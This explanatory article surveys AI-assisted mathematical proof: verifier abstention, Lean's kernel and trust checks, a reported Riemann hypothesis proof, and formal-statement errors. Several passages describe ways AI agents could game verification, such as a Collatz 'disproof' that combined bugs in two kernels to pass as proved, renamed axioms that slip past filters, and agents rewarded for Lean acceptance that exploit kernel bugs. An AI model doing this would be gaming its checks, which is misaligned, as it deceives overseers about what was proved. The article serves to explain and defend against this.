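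Ansatz limits such damage by recording which earlier claims each new claim depends on. If a claim turns out to be wrong, the program removes it and everything that depends on it. This works only for dependencies that the agents declared. Dead ends and counterexamples go into a separate record, labeled as such, and an agent that finds a claim in another project's records has to prove it again before using it. A large library of claims is not a sign of progress. Ansatz accepted 4,102 claims on problem 3 from June, more than on all nine other problems together, but proved only a special case.

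### Computation as a check

Calculations can test a claim without relying on another model's judgement. ProofCouncil's compute worker was most useful when it found cases in which an intermediate claim failed. Agreement in many cases, as in Claude's numerical checks on the zeta function, proves much less than a counterexample does. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

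*Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026) measured how much such calculations help. The study tested 15 models on 133 problems from research papers, each with a number or a formula as its answer. Every model attempted each problem once by reasoning alone and once with up to 15 calls to SageMath, a free program for algebra and other exact mathematics. SageMath raised the share of solved problems by 9.7 percentage points on average. Qwen 3.7-Max gained the most, rising from 42.1% to 69.9%, and GPT-5.5 had the highest score with SageMath, 75.2%, up from 67.7% without it.

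The strongest models used SageMath least. GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Opus usually finished within three or four rounds, while DeepSeek-V3.2 used its whole allowance on 90 of the 133 problems. Snopov and Magai conclude that strong models mainly use SageMath to verify an answer they have already reasoned out, whereas weaker ones search for the answer by computing. They infer this mostly from the number and length of the calls rather than measuring it directly.

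A calculation tests an answer only if it does not repeat the reasoning that produced the answer. If a model derives a wrong formula and then programs that formula, the program will return the same wrong number. By contrast, in the earlier problem about Alice's and Bob's bags, a program that listed all 30 possible exchanges would have found ten ways to end with matching bags, where the solver counted five.

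Tools also create errors. Four problems were solved only by models without SageMath. Calls often failed because the code was faulty or ran past the 45-second limit, and some models retried slight variations of a calculation that could never finish in time. After a failed call, Claude Sonnet 5's next call succeeded 16% of the time, compared with about 70% or more for the models that recovered best. An agent that runs out of time while searching for a counterexample has not learned whether one exists, so its log should not record the search as a passed check.

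### Declining to answer

An agent may submit nothing when it can't confirm its proof. Its coverage is the share of problems it answers, and its precision is the share of those answers that are right. An agent that answers 40 of 100 problems and gets 30 right has 40% coverage and 75% precision.

Siege, the only system that abstained in First Proof's October benchmark, is a "skill" for Claude, a set of written instructions that the model loads before it starts. Anthropic publishes a similar skill, *math-olympiad*, for competition problems. Like *QED*, it hides the solver's reasoning from the verifier. It tells the agent to treat any lemma that would settle a famous open problem as a sign of a gap, and to step back when the same gap appears twice.

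Siege submitted proofs for five of the ten problems and got three right, which gave it 50% coverage and 60% precision. ProofCouncil failed on only one problem, so public models could solve at least four of the five that Siege declined (3, 4, 8, 9 and 10). If Siege had submitted wrong proofs for all five, its precision would have fallen to 30%. Abstention made Siege's answers more trustworthy, but they were still less reliable than those of ProofCouncil, which answered every problem.

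Other systems decide whether to decline to answer as part of checking their work. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) has a model rewrite each solution as a series of states, each listing what the solution has established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem, and separate AI judges check each change. In the false proof that 2 = 1, the step from (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b) to a + b = b requires that a − b is not zero. That condition must appear in an earlier state with its own justification, and it has none, so a judge can see the gap without following the whole proof.

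Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 expert questions, mostly mathematical, with known answers. It certified 105 answers (56.8%), of which 96 (91.4%) were right. The solver alone was right on 83.8% of the questions. However, the solver was right on 58 of the 80 questions that Theoria declined, so a refusal was weak evidence that an answer was wrong.

A simpler method, in which Claude Opus rated its confidence in each answer, did as well. The 105 answers it rated highest were 92.4% right. The two methods made different mistakes, so they are useful together. The 36% of answers that passed Theoria and two such single-score judges were 97% right. On 95 proofs with one planted error each, Theoria's stepwise format caught 29 of the 32 hidden assumptions, while a judge that read the whole proof at once caught 20. The two did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems.

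### When the extra checking pays

Declining loses some right answers and avoids some wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c, certification pays when

c > right answers lost / wrong answers avoided

In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) ran Theoria on smaller open-weight models. The table applies this rule to three of their tests and to the 185 expert questions of Saldivar and Slivinski. Gupta and colleagues ran every test three times, so each problem in their tests counts three times.

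| Test | Right / wrong without checking | Right / wrong after certification | Checking pays if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (school competition) | 44 / 46 | 18 / 1 | 0.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 169 / 131 | 92 / 13 | 0.7 |
| Expert questions | 155 / 30 | 96 / 9 | 2.8 |
| MATH (easier competition problems) | 290 / 10 | 256 / 4 | 5.7 |

Checking helps most when the solver is often wrong. Certification raised precision by 46 points on AIME competition problems, to 94.7% at 21% coverage, and by 31 points on the science questions, to 87.6% at 35% coverage. On MATH, where the solver was already right 96.7% of the time, certification lost 34 right answers to avoid six wrong ones. If a wrong answer lost as many points as a right answer earned, as on the simplified First Proof scale, certification would raise the score on AIME and the science questions but not on the other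 tests.

The rule ignores how much computation the checking uses, and that computation might do more good elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues had the solver answer each science question eight times, which used about as much output as the verifier, and kept only the answers with the most agreement. At the same 35% coverage, 82.9% of these answers were right, compared with 87.6% for the verifier, but with only 100 questions the difference could easily be due to chance. Voting among 30 answers, which used more computation than the verifier, reached 92.7% at 41% coverage. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, so it does not work for proofs.

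Low coverage may also have little to do with caution. In the AIME test, only two of the 90 attempts ended in a recorded refusal, while 69 ended because the program stalled or crashed. In a separate run on 100 problems, 52 never reached a judge because the model could not put its solution into the required format. As in Xu and colleagues' agent, grouping these cases with rejections makes the judges look stricter than they were.

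All these precision figures count right answers, whether or not the arguments behind them are valid. Gupta and colleagues showed the 105 certified solutions from the science test to outside AI auditors without the answer key. The auditors accepted between 61% and 68% of them, although 87.6% had the right answer. No person checked the auditors' verdicts, so some may be wrong.

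## What does a computer-checked proof guarantee?

An agent that checks its own drafts relies on a language model for the final verdict, and the model sometimes accepts a wrong proof. A proof assistant such as Lean instead uses a fixed program that applies rules of logic. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem, exactly as written in Lean, follows from a short list of axioms (statements accepted without proof). This guarantee fails only if the checking software has a fault or somebody has tampered with the check. Mathematicians accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on this basis. In July 2026, a fault led two separate checkers to accept a false proof about a famous open problem.

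### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Programming languages sort values into types. The value 7 is a number and the value "seven" is a piece of text, and a program that tries to divide a piece of text by 2 gets an error. Lean extends the idea to mathematics. Every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type, which Lean users call a term. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement. This theorem takes three lines:

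```
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) :
    q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

In English, it reads, "Let p and q be any two statements, and let h be a proof that p and q both hold. Then q and p both hold. The proof is the second half of h followed by the first half." The symbol ∧ means "and", and Prop is Lean's word for a statement.

The last line is the proof. Since h proves "p and q", h.right proves q and h.left proves p. Pairing them in that order proves "q and p", the goal stated in the second line. If h.left came first, the pair would prove "p and q". A human reader would accept that because the two statements are equivalent, but Lean would reject it because the types differ.

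The false proof that 2 = 1 fails in the same way. Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, has a theorem for cancelling a factor, and one of its inputs is a proof that the factor is not zero. The false proof needs to cancel a − b, which is zero, so there is no such input and the term stays incomplete.

People rarely write long proofs as terms. They use tactics, which build the term for them. *Lean (proof assistant)* shows that a single tactic, grind, can prove that "p and q" implies "q and p". Tactics are large programs, and they have bugs. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) describe a bug in grind that in one case produced an invalid proof. The bug did no harm because the kernel rejected the proof.

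The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks finished terms, and every proof has to pass through it. The code that builds a term does not have to be trustworthy, because the kernel applies the same rules even if the term comes from a buggy tactic or a language model.

Repeated attempts are much less dangerous with a kernel than with an AI verifier, which is likely to accept a wrong proof eventually if it is given enough drafts. The kernel gives the same result on the same draft every time, and it accepts a wrong draft only if the draft happens to exploit a bug in the kernel. The risk is greater if the agent looks for such bugs.

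### What the check takes for granted

When Lean accepts a theorem, the editor shows two blue ticks beside it. Lean's reference manual explains what the ticks don't guarantee and describes a series of stronger checks.

Lean has three standard axioms besides its basic rules. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same object, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4. The third picks an element from any nonempty collection. Logicians have shown that Lean's logic with these axioms is consistent if ordinary set theory, extended with certain very large infinite sets, is consistent. Users can add their own axioms, but Lean's *Axioms* warns that a false one undermines every proof that uses it. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on.

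**Unfinished steps.** To sketch a long argument in Lean, an author can write `sorry` in place of a proof and fill it in later. The blue ticks still appear beside a theorem that uses an unfinished lemma, as long as the theorem's own proof is complete. Lean treats each `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx`, so `#print axioms` lists it.

Some proofs need a long calculation, such as a check of many cases. Lean's kernel can do this by applying definitions one at a time, but that is slow. An author can instead have Lean compile the calculation, run it at full speed, and accept the result as an axiom. The theorem then depends on the compiler being correct, and on every fast routine that a library uses in place of a slower definition. If one routine disagrees with its definition, an author can use it to prove something false.

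`#print axioms` also shows these shortcuts. Older versions of Lean list them under the name Lean.trustCompiler. Since version 4.29, they appear under names derived from the theorem. Axiom Math's *verify proof* warns that if a filter accepts every axiom with such a name, somebody can get a false axiom past it by giving it a matching name. External checkers don't have Lean's compiler, so they cannot check these proofs.

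Lean projects consist of many files, which Lean processes, or "builds". The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* asks authors to confirm that the build includes the file with the main theorem. If it doesn't, the project can build without errors even though Lean never checked the proof. The guide also asks for a complete project that fixes the versions of Lean and Mathlib, since a file that works with one version may fail with the next.

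Building a project also runs its tactics, and a tactic can do anything a program can. It could insert a theorem that the kernel never checked, or tamper with the computer. A tool called lean4checker catches unchecked theorems by running the build's stored results through the kernel again, but it cannot help if the build has already compromised the computer.

The table gives the main checks in order of strength. Each also catches what the earlier ones catch.

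| Check | What it adds | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks | Finds gaps in the theorem's own proof and bugs in tactics | Honest imported files without false axioms |
| `#print axioms` | Finds unfinished lemmas and extra axioms anywhere underneath | Honest imported files |
| lean4checker | Finds theorems that bypassed the kernel during the build | Intact stored files and an intact computer |
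| comparator | Finds altered statements and contains malicious code | A correct reference statement, the sandbox and the kernel |

### Checking a proof that may be dishonest

Lean's manual recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs. An honest proof may contain mistakes, but its author wants it to be valid. A malicious proof contains code meant to mislead the user or exploit a bug. The manual puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. This makes sense even if the model intends no harm, because an agent that tries thousands of ways to get a proof accepted may find one that works even though the proof is invalid.

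The simplest way to mislead a reader with a computer-checked proof doesn't require a bug in the checker. Lean's notation is so flexible that an author can redefine the natural numbers, or addition, and then prove something that looks like Fermat's last theorem but means something else. The kernel will correctly accept the proof, because the redefined statement is true. To catch this, somebody has to compare the theorem with a statement from a source they trust.

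In May 2025 Rute (2025) proposed on the Lean community's chat forum that a program should make this comparison. He also argued that it should not rely on `#print axioms`, which is code for displaying information to users and may have bugs. The tool that now does the job is comparator. According to ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, the user supplies a "challenge" file that states the theorem, the proposed solution, the name of the theorem and the axioms that the proof may use. Comparator then works in four steps:

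1. It builds the proposed solution in a sandbox, a closed environment from which the code cannot reach the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the finished proof as a plain file of definitions and terms. Nothing in this file can run.
3. Outside the sandbox, it reads the file and sends every proof through the kernel again.
4. It confirms that the theorem in the file matches the one in the challenge and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

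Another advantage of the exported file is that any program that can read its format can check it. Lean's rules are precise enough that programmers have written many independent kernels. The best known is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, while the official kernel is in C++. Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, lists checkers in languages including Java, Python, Fortran and COBOL. According to Hindustan Times, this variety is useful because a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

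### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge announced his proof on 20 November 2026 in a four-page note on his website. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he and Claude had started serious work on 6 October. They made the decisive step on 15 November by combining several methods, and had a more general result a day later.

Alpöge released the proof as a Lean library instead of a paper. It has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, called modules. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take 603 days. Alpöge acknowledges that the proof uses methods outside his field that he does not fully understand, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

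The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint declaration certifying that both the statement and the proof are correct. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints it in full. The communities used four criteria from a post on the blog of the Xena Project, Kevin Buzzard's effort to bring Lean into mathematics. The post is dated 12 November, eight days before the proof was announced.

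1. **The formal statement is correct.** Alpöge's theorem uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted that definition.
2. **The library compiles.** Dozens of people built it without errors, and all of them obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves the correct statement.** Members of the community wrote a file that contains only the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode of the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement.
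4. **The proof is valid.** The official kernel, con-leche, another checker called con-ron, and several third-party checkers in different programming languages accepted the exported proof.

The third criterion rules out the trick with redefined numbers. For the fourth, the communities ran the checkers on the exported file, so any malicious code in the library could not have interfered.

Unlike the other checkers, con-leche and con-ron each come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as the axioms of set theory hold. They would therefore still reject a proof of a false theorem even if all the other kernels shared a mistake or Lean's logic itself had a flaw. Some such assumption is unavoidable. Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary mathematics cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof that Lean's logic is sound has to start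 from something outside that logic. Mathematicians already rely on set theory for nearly everything else.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log of his own checks. He compiled all 175,187 modules without errors. Alpöge and Claude had taken about six weeks to find the proof, but Nanoda accepted the exported version in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A fourth program, lean4lean, checked the library module by module. Five modules reached a limit on the number of calculation steps, then passed when Sutherland raised the limit and ran them again. He recorded that these modules had reached the limit, not that they had been rejected, unlike the agent whose program stored every failed call to a verifier as "not approved".

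Sutherland also looked for hidden assumptions, since a proof that assumed the Riemann hypothesis would be worthless. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

The latest reported version of the log dates from 16:10 UTC on 22 November. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* reports that the log records an independent rebuild of the library and that some full replays were still running. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the unfinished runs were an end-to-end check and a repeat check of the complete export with the official kernel. None of the completed checks had found an error. The verdict did not depend on the unfinished runs, because the joint statement had already listed the official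 kernel among the checkers that accepted the export.

The five theorems cover the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to all Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed among the remainders after division by a fixed number. The proof does not extend to the broader families of L-functions for which mathematicians have made the same conjecture.

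On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The listing reflects those rules, not doubt about the proof.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

Four months earlier, Lean had accepted a proof that was wrong. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians had failed to settle the conjecture for nearly a century.

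On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a version of nanoda accepted it. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes at length from Lean creator Leonardo de Moura's account of what happened.

The proof used two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions. Nanoda checked that part but failed to check a name that appears in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that the official kernel did not check, so both checkers accepted the proof.

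On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that has no valid proof. Every other statement follows from False, just as 2 = 1 implies that every number is zero, so anyone with a proof of False can "prove" the Collatz conjecture, its opposite, or anything else. Gopinathan's short version therefore showed that the long proof had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture.

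Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and new releases followed. According to de Moura, the bug was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger it, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the same definitions. The proof had to bypass that stage and send a definition straight to the kernel.

According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), the bug could be exploited even with comparator, the strongest check in Lean's manual. Comparator had sent the proof to the official kernel, which contained the bug. Nanoda's developers had fixed their own bug a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. The notes recommend that anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs update both Lean and nanoda.

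It isn't clear how the AI system came to combine the two bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced in the same month because AI models had recently become strong enough to find them.

Hindustan Times is right that two kernels are unlikely to have the same bug, but a false proof can use a different bug in each. An honest author is very unlikely to stumble into both at once, but an agent that searches for weaknesses can look for them one at a time. Kernels written in different programming languages can also share a bug if one is a translation of the other. Lean4lean had the official kernel's bug because that part of its code was modeled on the official version.

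Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a critical comment on the episode, notes that people have found similar bugs in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle, which is much older. Its title raises the question of which features belong in the kernel. The bug was in the kernel's handling of an elaborate kind of definition, and each feature that the developers put into the kernel is more code that has to be right.

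### The search for more bugs

Developers and outside researchers then used AI to look for more faults. Lean's release notes between 22 July and 14 September 2026 describe eight faults, including the Collatz bug, that could have let a false theorem pass as proved.

Patrick Hulin had found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), it required malicious code to run in the same process as the kernel, where such code already had simpler ways to cheat. Comparator keeps such code out of the kernel's process, so it was not affected. The August release fixed the Collatz bug and three new faults. The Collatz bug and one of the new faults could get past comparator if the user did not also run a checker such as nanoda.

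Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the last three bugs, which he found with the company's internal models. The notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026) describe two in the kernel itself and one in the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while Lean runs. Nanoda rejected both false proofs that an OpenAI agent built from one of the kernel bugs, but it accepted a false proof based on the other. The memory bug could be exploited only on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. All three bugs required a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for mathematicians who check their own work.

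Code outside the kernel can be the weak point even when the kernel's logic is right. In September the security company Trail of Bits produced a short, meaningless "proof" of Fermat's last theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked with its blue ticks. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the problem to a function that extracts pieces of text. The company found the problem while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, and the next version of Lean fixed it.

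The developers also added checks that no known bug required. The kernel now verifies some of the rules it generates, and it rejects certain definitions that earlier stages of Lean already rejected. Lean also no longer builds with old versions of the library it uses for arithmetic on large numbers, because those versions contained errors that could in rare cases lead to a wrong result.

Lean Kernel Arena runs every listed checker on the same set of valid and deliberately invalid proofs. The arena's *Checker "official"* reports that version 4.35.0 of the official kernel accepts all 97 valid proofs and rejects all 150 invalid ones. *Checker "nanoda"* lists no wrong verdicts in either group, but counts only 148 of the 150 invalid proofs as rejected. The arena cannot distinguish nanoda's rejections from other failures, so some of those 148 may be crashes. *Checker "lean4lean"* records seven wrong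 verdicts on the invalid proofs, so lean4lean's approval of the Riemann hypothesis proof is weaker evidence than the other checkers' approval. Even a perfect score is little evidence against bugs that nobody has found yet, since nobody could have written a test for them.

These faults also matter for training, because an agent rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof gets the same reward for exploiting a kernel bug as for proving the theorem. This reward is still much harder to cheat than an AI verifier's verdict, but the discoveries of July and September show that strong models can find such bugs. A developer can reduce the risk by checking every accepted proof with an up-to-date second kernel and treating any disagreement as a warning.

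### Where the remaining doubt lies

How far a reader can trust a formally checked proof depends on which checks someone has run. If an agent reports only that its proof "compiles in Lean", the theorem may still rest on an unfinished lemma or an extra axiom, which one command can reveal. If the agent had reason to cheat, someone also needs to compare the theorem with a trusted statement and check the proof with a second, up-to-date kernel that was developed separately. Few AI proofs get the scrutiny that the Riemann hypothesis received within two days.

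The logic of the Riemann hypothesis proof is less open to doubt than that of almost any long proof on paper. A false proof would have had to get past the official kernel, nanoda, several other checkers, and two checkers formally proven to accept no false theorem. Those formal proofs cover the two checkers' logic, but not the compiler that turned each one into a running program or the computer that ran it. A fault there would have had to produce the same wrong verdict in different programs on different people's machines. If set theory were inconsistent, the guarantee would fail, but so would the foundation of most other mathematics.

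A formal check covers only what is in the Lean files. If an agent also writes a paper about its theorem, the paper can contain a wrong step or describe the theorem inaccurately, and the check will not catch the error. The files can also pass the check without making sense to anyone, and Alpöge still wants to understand his own proof better and simplify it.

The kernel also can't detect a formal statement that differs from what mathematicians meant. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the definition in Mathlib. Most theorems that agents prove have no vetted definition, so somebody, often the agent itself, also has to write the formal statement.

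## How do we know that the formal statement says what was meant?

We know only if people have read the formal statement and tested it. The kernel checks a proof only against that statement, so it accepts a valid proof even if the statement is weaker than the intended theorem or about something else. Statement fidelity, the match between the formal statement and the intended theorem, has to be checked separately. Mistakes are common. Experts who wrote and reviewed Lean versions of 50 theorems from a leading journal got 11 of them wrong.

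### Three statements that look right

Ordinary mathematics treats an expression such as 1/0 as meaningless. In Lean, every function has to return a value for every input, so Lean and Mathlib assign such expressions a value, usually 0. The natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 in the natural numbers is also 0.

FormalMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), includes an exercise about two sets. M contains the numbers a² + 1 and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N consists of 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and M has the same members except 1. So M lies inside N and is smaller, which Lean writes as ⊂:

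```
theorem M_inside_N :
    {x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
    {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4*b + 5}
```

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that the subtraction makes this Lean statement false. For b = 1, Lean computes 1 − 4 as 0 and then adds 5. The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 of b all give 5, so Lean's version of N begins at 5 and lacks the number 2, which M contains. No agent can prove the statement, and the benchmark counts every attempt as the agent's failure.

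The opposite can also happen. Lean accepts this theorem with a one-line proof:

```
theorem zero_reciprocal : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

The statement "Some real number has a reciprocal of zero" is false on paper but true in Lean, because Lean defines division by zero to be zero, so x = 0 satisfies it. Lean's logic stays sound because Mathlib's rules for division include conditions where they need them. For example, cancelling a factor requires it to be nonzero, which blocks the false proof of 2 = 1. But a theorem with a denominator may cover the case where the denominator is zero, even if its author never considered it.

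The third example is a definition from an early version of Formal Conjectures, a public collection of research problems in Lean that Google DeepMind started. It describes polynomials with only odd coefficients, like x² + 3x + 5:

```
def HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

In words, the definition is "For every i, the coefficient of xⁱ in f is odd." But x² + 3x + 5 also has a coefficient of x³, which is 0, and 0 is even. Every polynomial has this problem, so none satisfies the definition. A theorem that begins "let f be a polynomial with odd coefficients" is therefore vacuous, meaning that it applies to no polynomial, and Lean would accept a proof that every such f equals 7. The corrected definition requires odd coefficients only up to the highest power that occurs in f.

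A single unintended case can have the same effect. Another FormalMath problem assumes that, for every positive n, certain numbers summed over the divisors of n equal 2ⁿ. The Lean version also includes n = 0. In Mathlib, the set of divisors of 0 is empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies 0 = 1, and a prover can use that contradiction to prove the theorem without any number theory.

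### How a model translates a statement

Autoformalization usually runs in a loop. A model reads the informal theorem, looks up the Mathlib definitions it needs and drafts a Lean statement. Lean reports unknown names and mismatched types, and the model revises the draft until Lean accepts it. The accepted statement is meaningful, but its meaning may differ from that of the informal theorem. Jiang and colleagues therefore call autoformalization a specification task rather than a change of notation.

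The loop can even hide errors. When Lean's autoImplicit setting is on, a misspelled name may become a new variable about which the theorem assumes nothing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching it off so that Lean reports the misspelling.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) sorts 291 corrected mistakes by cause. It attributes 140 to misrepresenting the source, for instance by dropping a hypothesis or confusing "for all" with "there exists". Another 103 came from Lean's conventions, such as the ones above, and nine from its syntax. The other 39 came from the source: mathematicians had left a convention unstated, a problem had changed as people copied it, or, in one case, the problem was wrong. The published wording of Erdős problem 728 left out an upper bound, without which the problem is trivial, so a literal translation would have been trivial too.

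Omitting one condition from a formal statement can turn an open problem into an easy one. The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions concerns shapes that resemble a sphere. According to *h1* (2026), a Lean version in Formal Conjectures omitted the Hausdorff condition, which requires that any two distinct points lie in regions that do not overlap. Without it, the statement also covers spaces that topologists exclude, and some of these are counterexamples. A contributor has since added the condition and a Lean proof that the old statement was false. If an agent had found that proof first, it could have announced a disproof of the conjecture, and Lean's kernel would have accepted the proof.

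Problems that ask for an answer need an extra safeguard. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest number with some property. If an agent may define the answer itself, it can define it as "the smallest number with that property" and trivially prove this correct. Lean accepts the proof, so a person has to judge whether the answer is informative.

### Four ways to test a translation

One way to check a formal statement is to have two models translate the theorem separately, then use Lean to check a proof that each version implies the other. Agreement is good evidence if the translations were independent, but both may contain the same mistake, such as allowing n = 0. Any two proven theorems imply each other, because a true statement follows from anything, so in this sense Fermat's last theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. The test is therefore informative only if the proof goes directly from one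 version to the other, without proving either on its own. If no proof is found, the versions may still be equivalent in a way that is hard to prove.

One way to check a Lean statement is to translate it back into English. A second model, which has not seen the original, writes the translation, and a person compares it with the original. Someone who can't read Lean can then notice a missing hypothesis. The method works less well for hidden conventions, such as Lean's rule that subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. A model that reads `b^2 - 4*b + 5` will probably write "b² − 4b + 5", which matches the original exactly even if Lean's rule changes the value.

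A third test is to prove easy consequences of a definition. If the definition of odd coefficients were right, it should be possible to prove in Lean that x + 1 has them, so the failure of that proof would expose the mistake. More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures (2,752 of 7,559) are tests of this kind or basic facts about new definitions. The maintainers also run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, on the collection, and most of the proofs and disproofs it finds turn out to result from misstatements. A surprisingly short proof of an open problem is therefore a reason to reread the formal statement. But tests catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for, and a statement that is slightly too weak may pass them all.

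Experts can also read the Lean statement itself. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents 50 theorems that people formalized by hand and then reviewed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then checked the formal statements and found errors in 11 that the reviewers had passed. In seven more cases the formal statement matched the published theorem, but the theorem was false as written because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. Authors and expert readers tend to supply such assumptions without noticing.

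People also have to supervise AI auditors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to check 92 problems from published benchmarks for six kinds of error. It found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real, so a person would have to check about four reports to find one real error. The Annals team checked each reported error by hand before changing anything.

### How many published statements are wrong

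Three collections show how often errors get through.

| Collection | Statements examined | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Annals theorems | 50, written and reviewed by people | 11 misstated (22%) |
| Formal Conjectures | 100, picked at random from those not marked as open problems | 14 unfaithful (14%) |
| miniF2F, a set of competition problems | 488 | 16 impossible to prove (3%) |

These figures are minimums, and they measure different things. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), the source of the last row, also found statements that were too easy or left out part of the problem, but its 3% figure does not count them. In the Formal Conjectures sample, half of the statements were tests, basic facts or textbook results, so the rate for research problems may be higher.

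Some faulty statements give a prover undeserved credit, while others lower its score because they are impossible to prove. Of the 14 faulty statements from Formal Conjectures, seven were at least as hard as the intended ones, four were impossible and only three were weaker. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 broken problems, one prover's score on them rose from zero to three and another's from zero to two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered the pass rates.

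The same team ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they proved there was a defect. Half of these came from one benchmark that relied on axioms, which a prover can cite instead of proving anything. The total is not an error rate, because several of the 13 versions are copies of the same problems.

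The risk that a formal statement doesn't say what was meant also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test built on conjectures about integer sequences, notes that such conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. A statement about a manifold, by contrast, rests on a long chain of definitions, and a mistake in any one of them changes what the theorem means.

### Statements that existed before the proof

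The Riemann hypothesis had a formal statement long before it had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced it, which also built up the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib and proved a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes. Mathlib's definition is short:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
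    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, the statement is "If the zeta function is zero at s, and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2." The even negative numbers are the zeros mathematicians call trivial. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean has to assign one. If that value were 0, then 1 would be a zero whose real part is not 1/2, and the statement without this condition would be false however the other zeros behaved. Mathlib's value is about −0.98, so the condition changes nothing, but it lets a reader check the statement without knowing that value.

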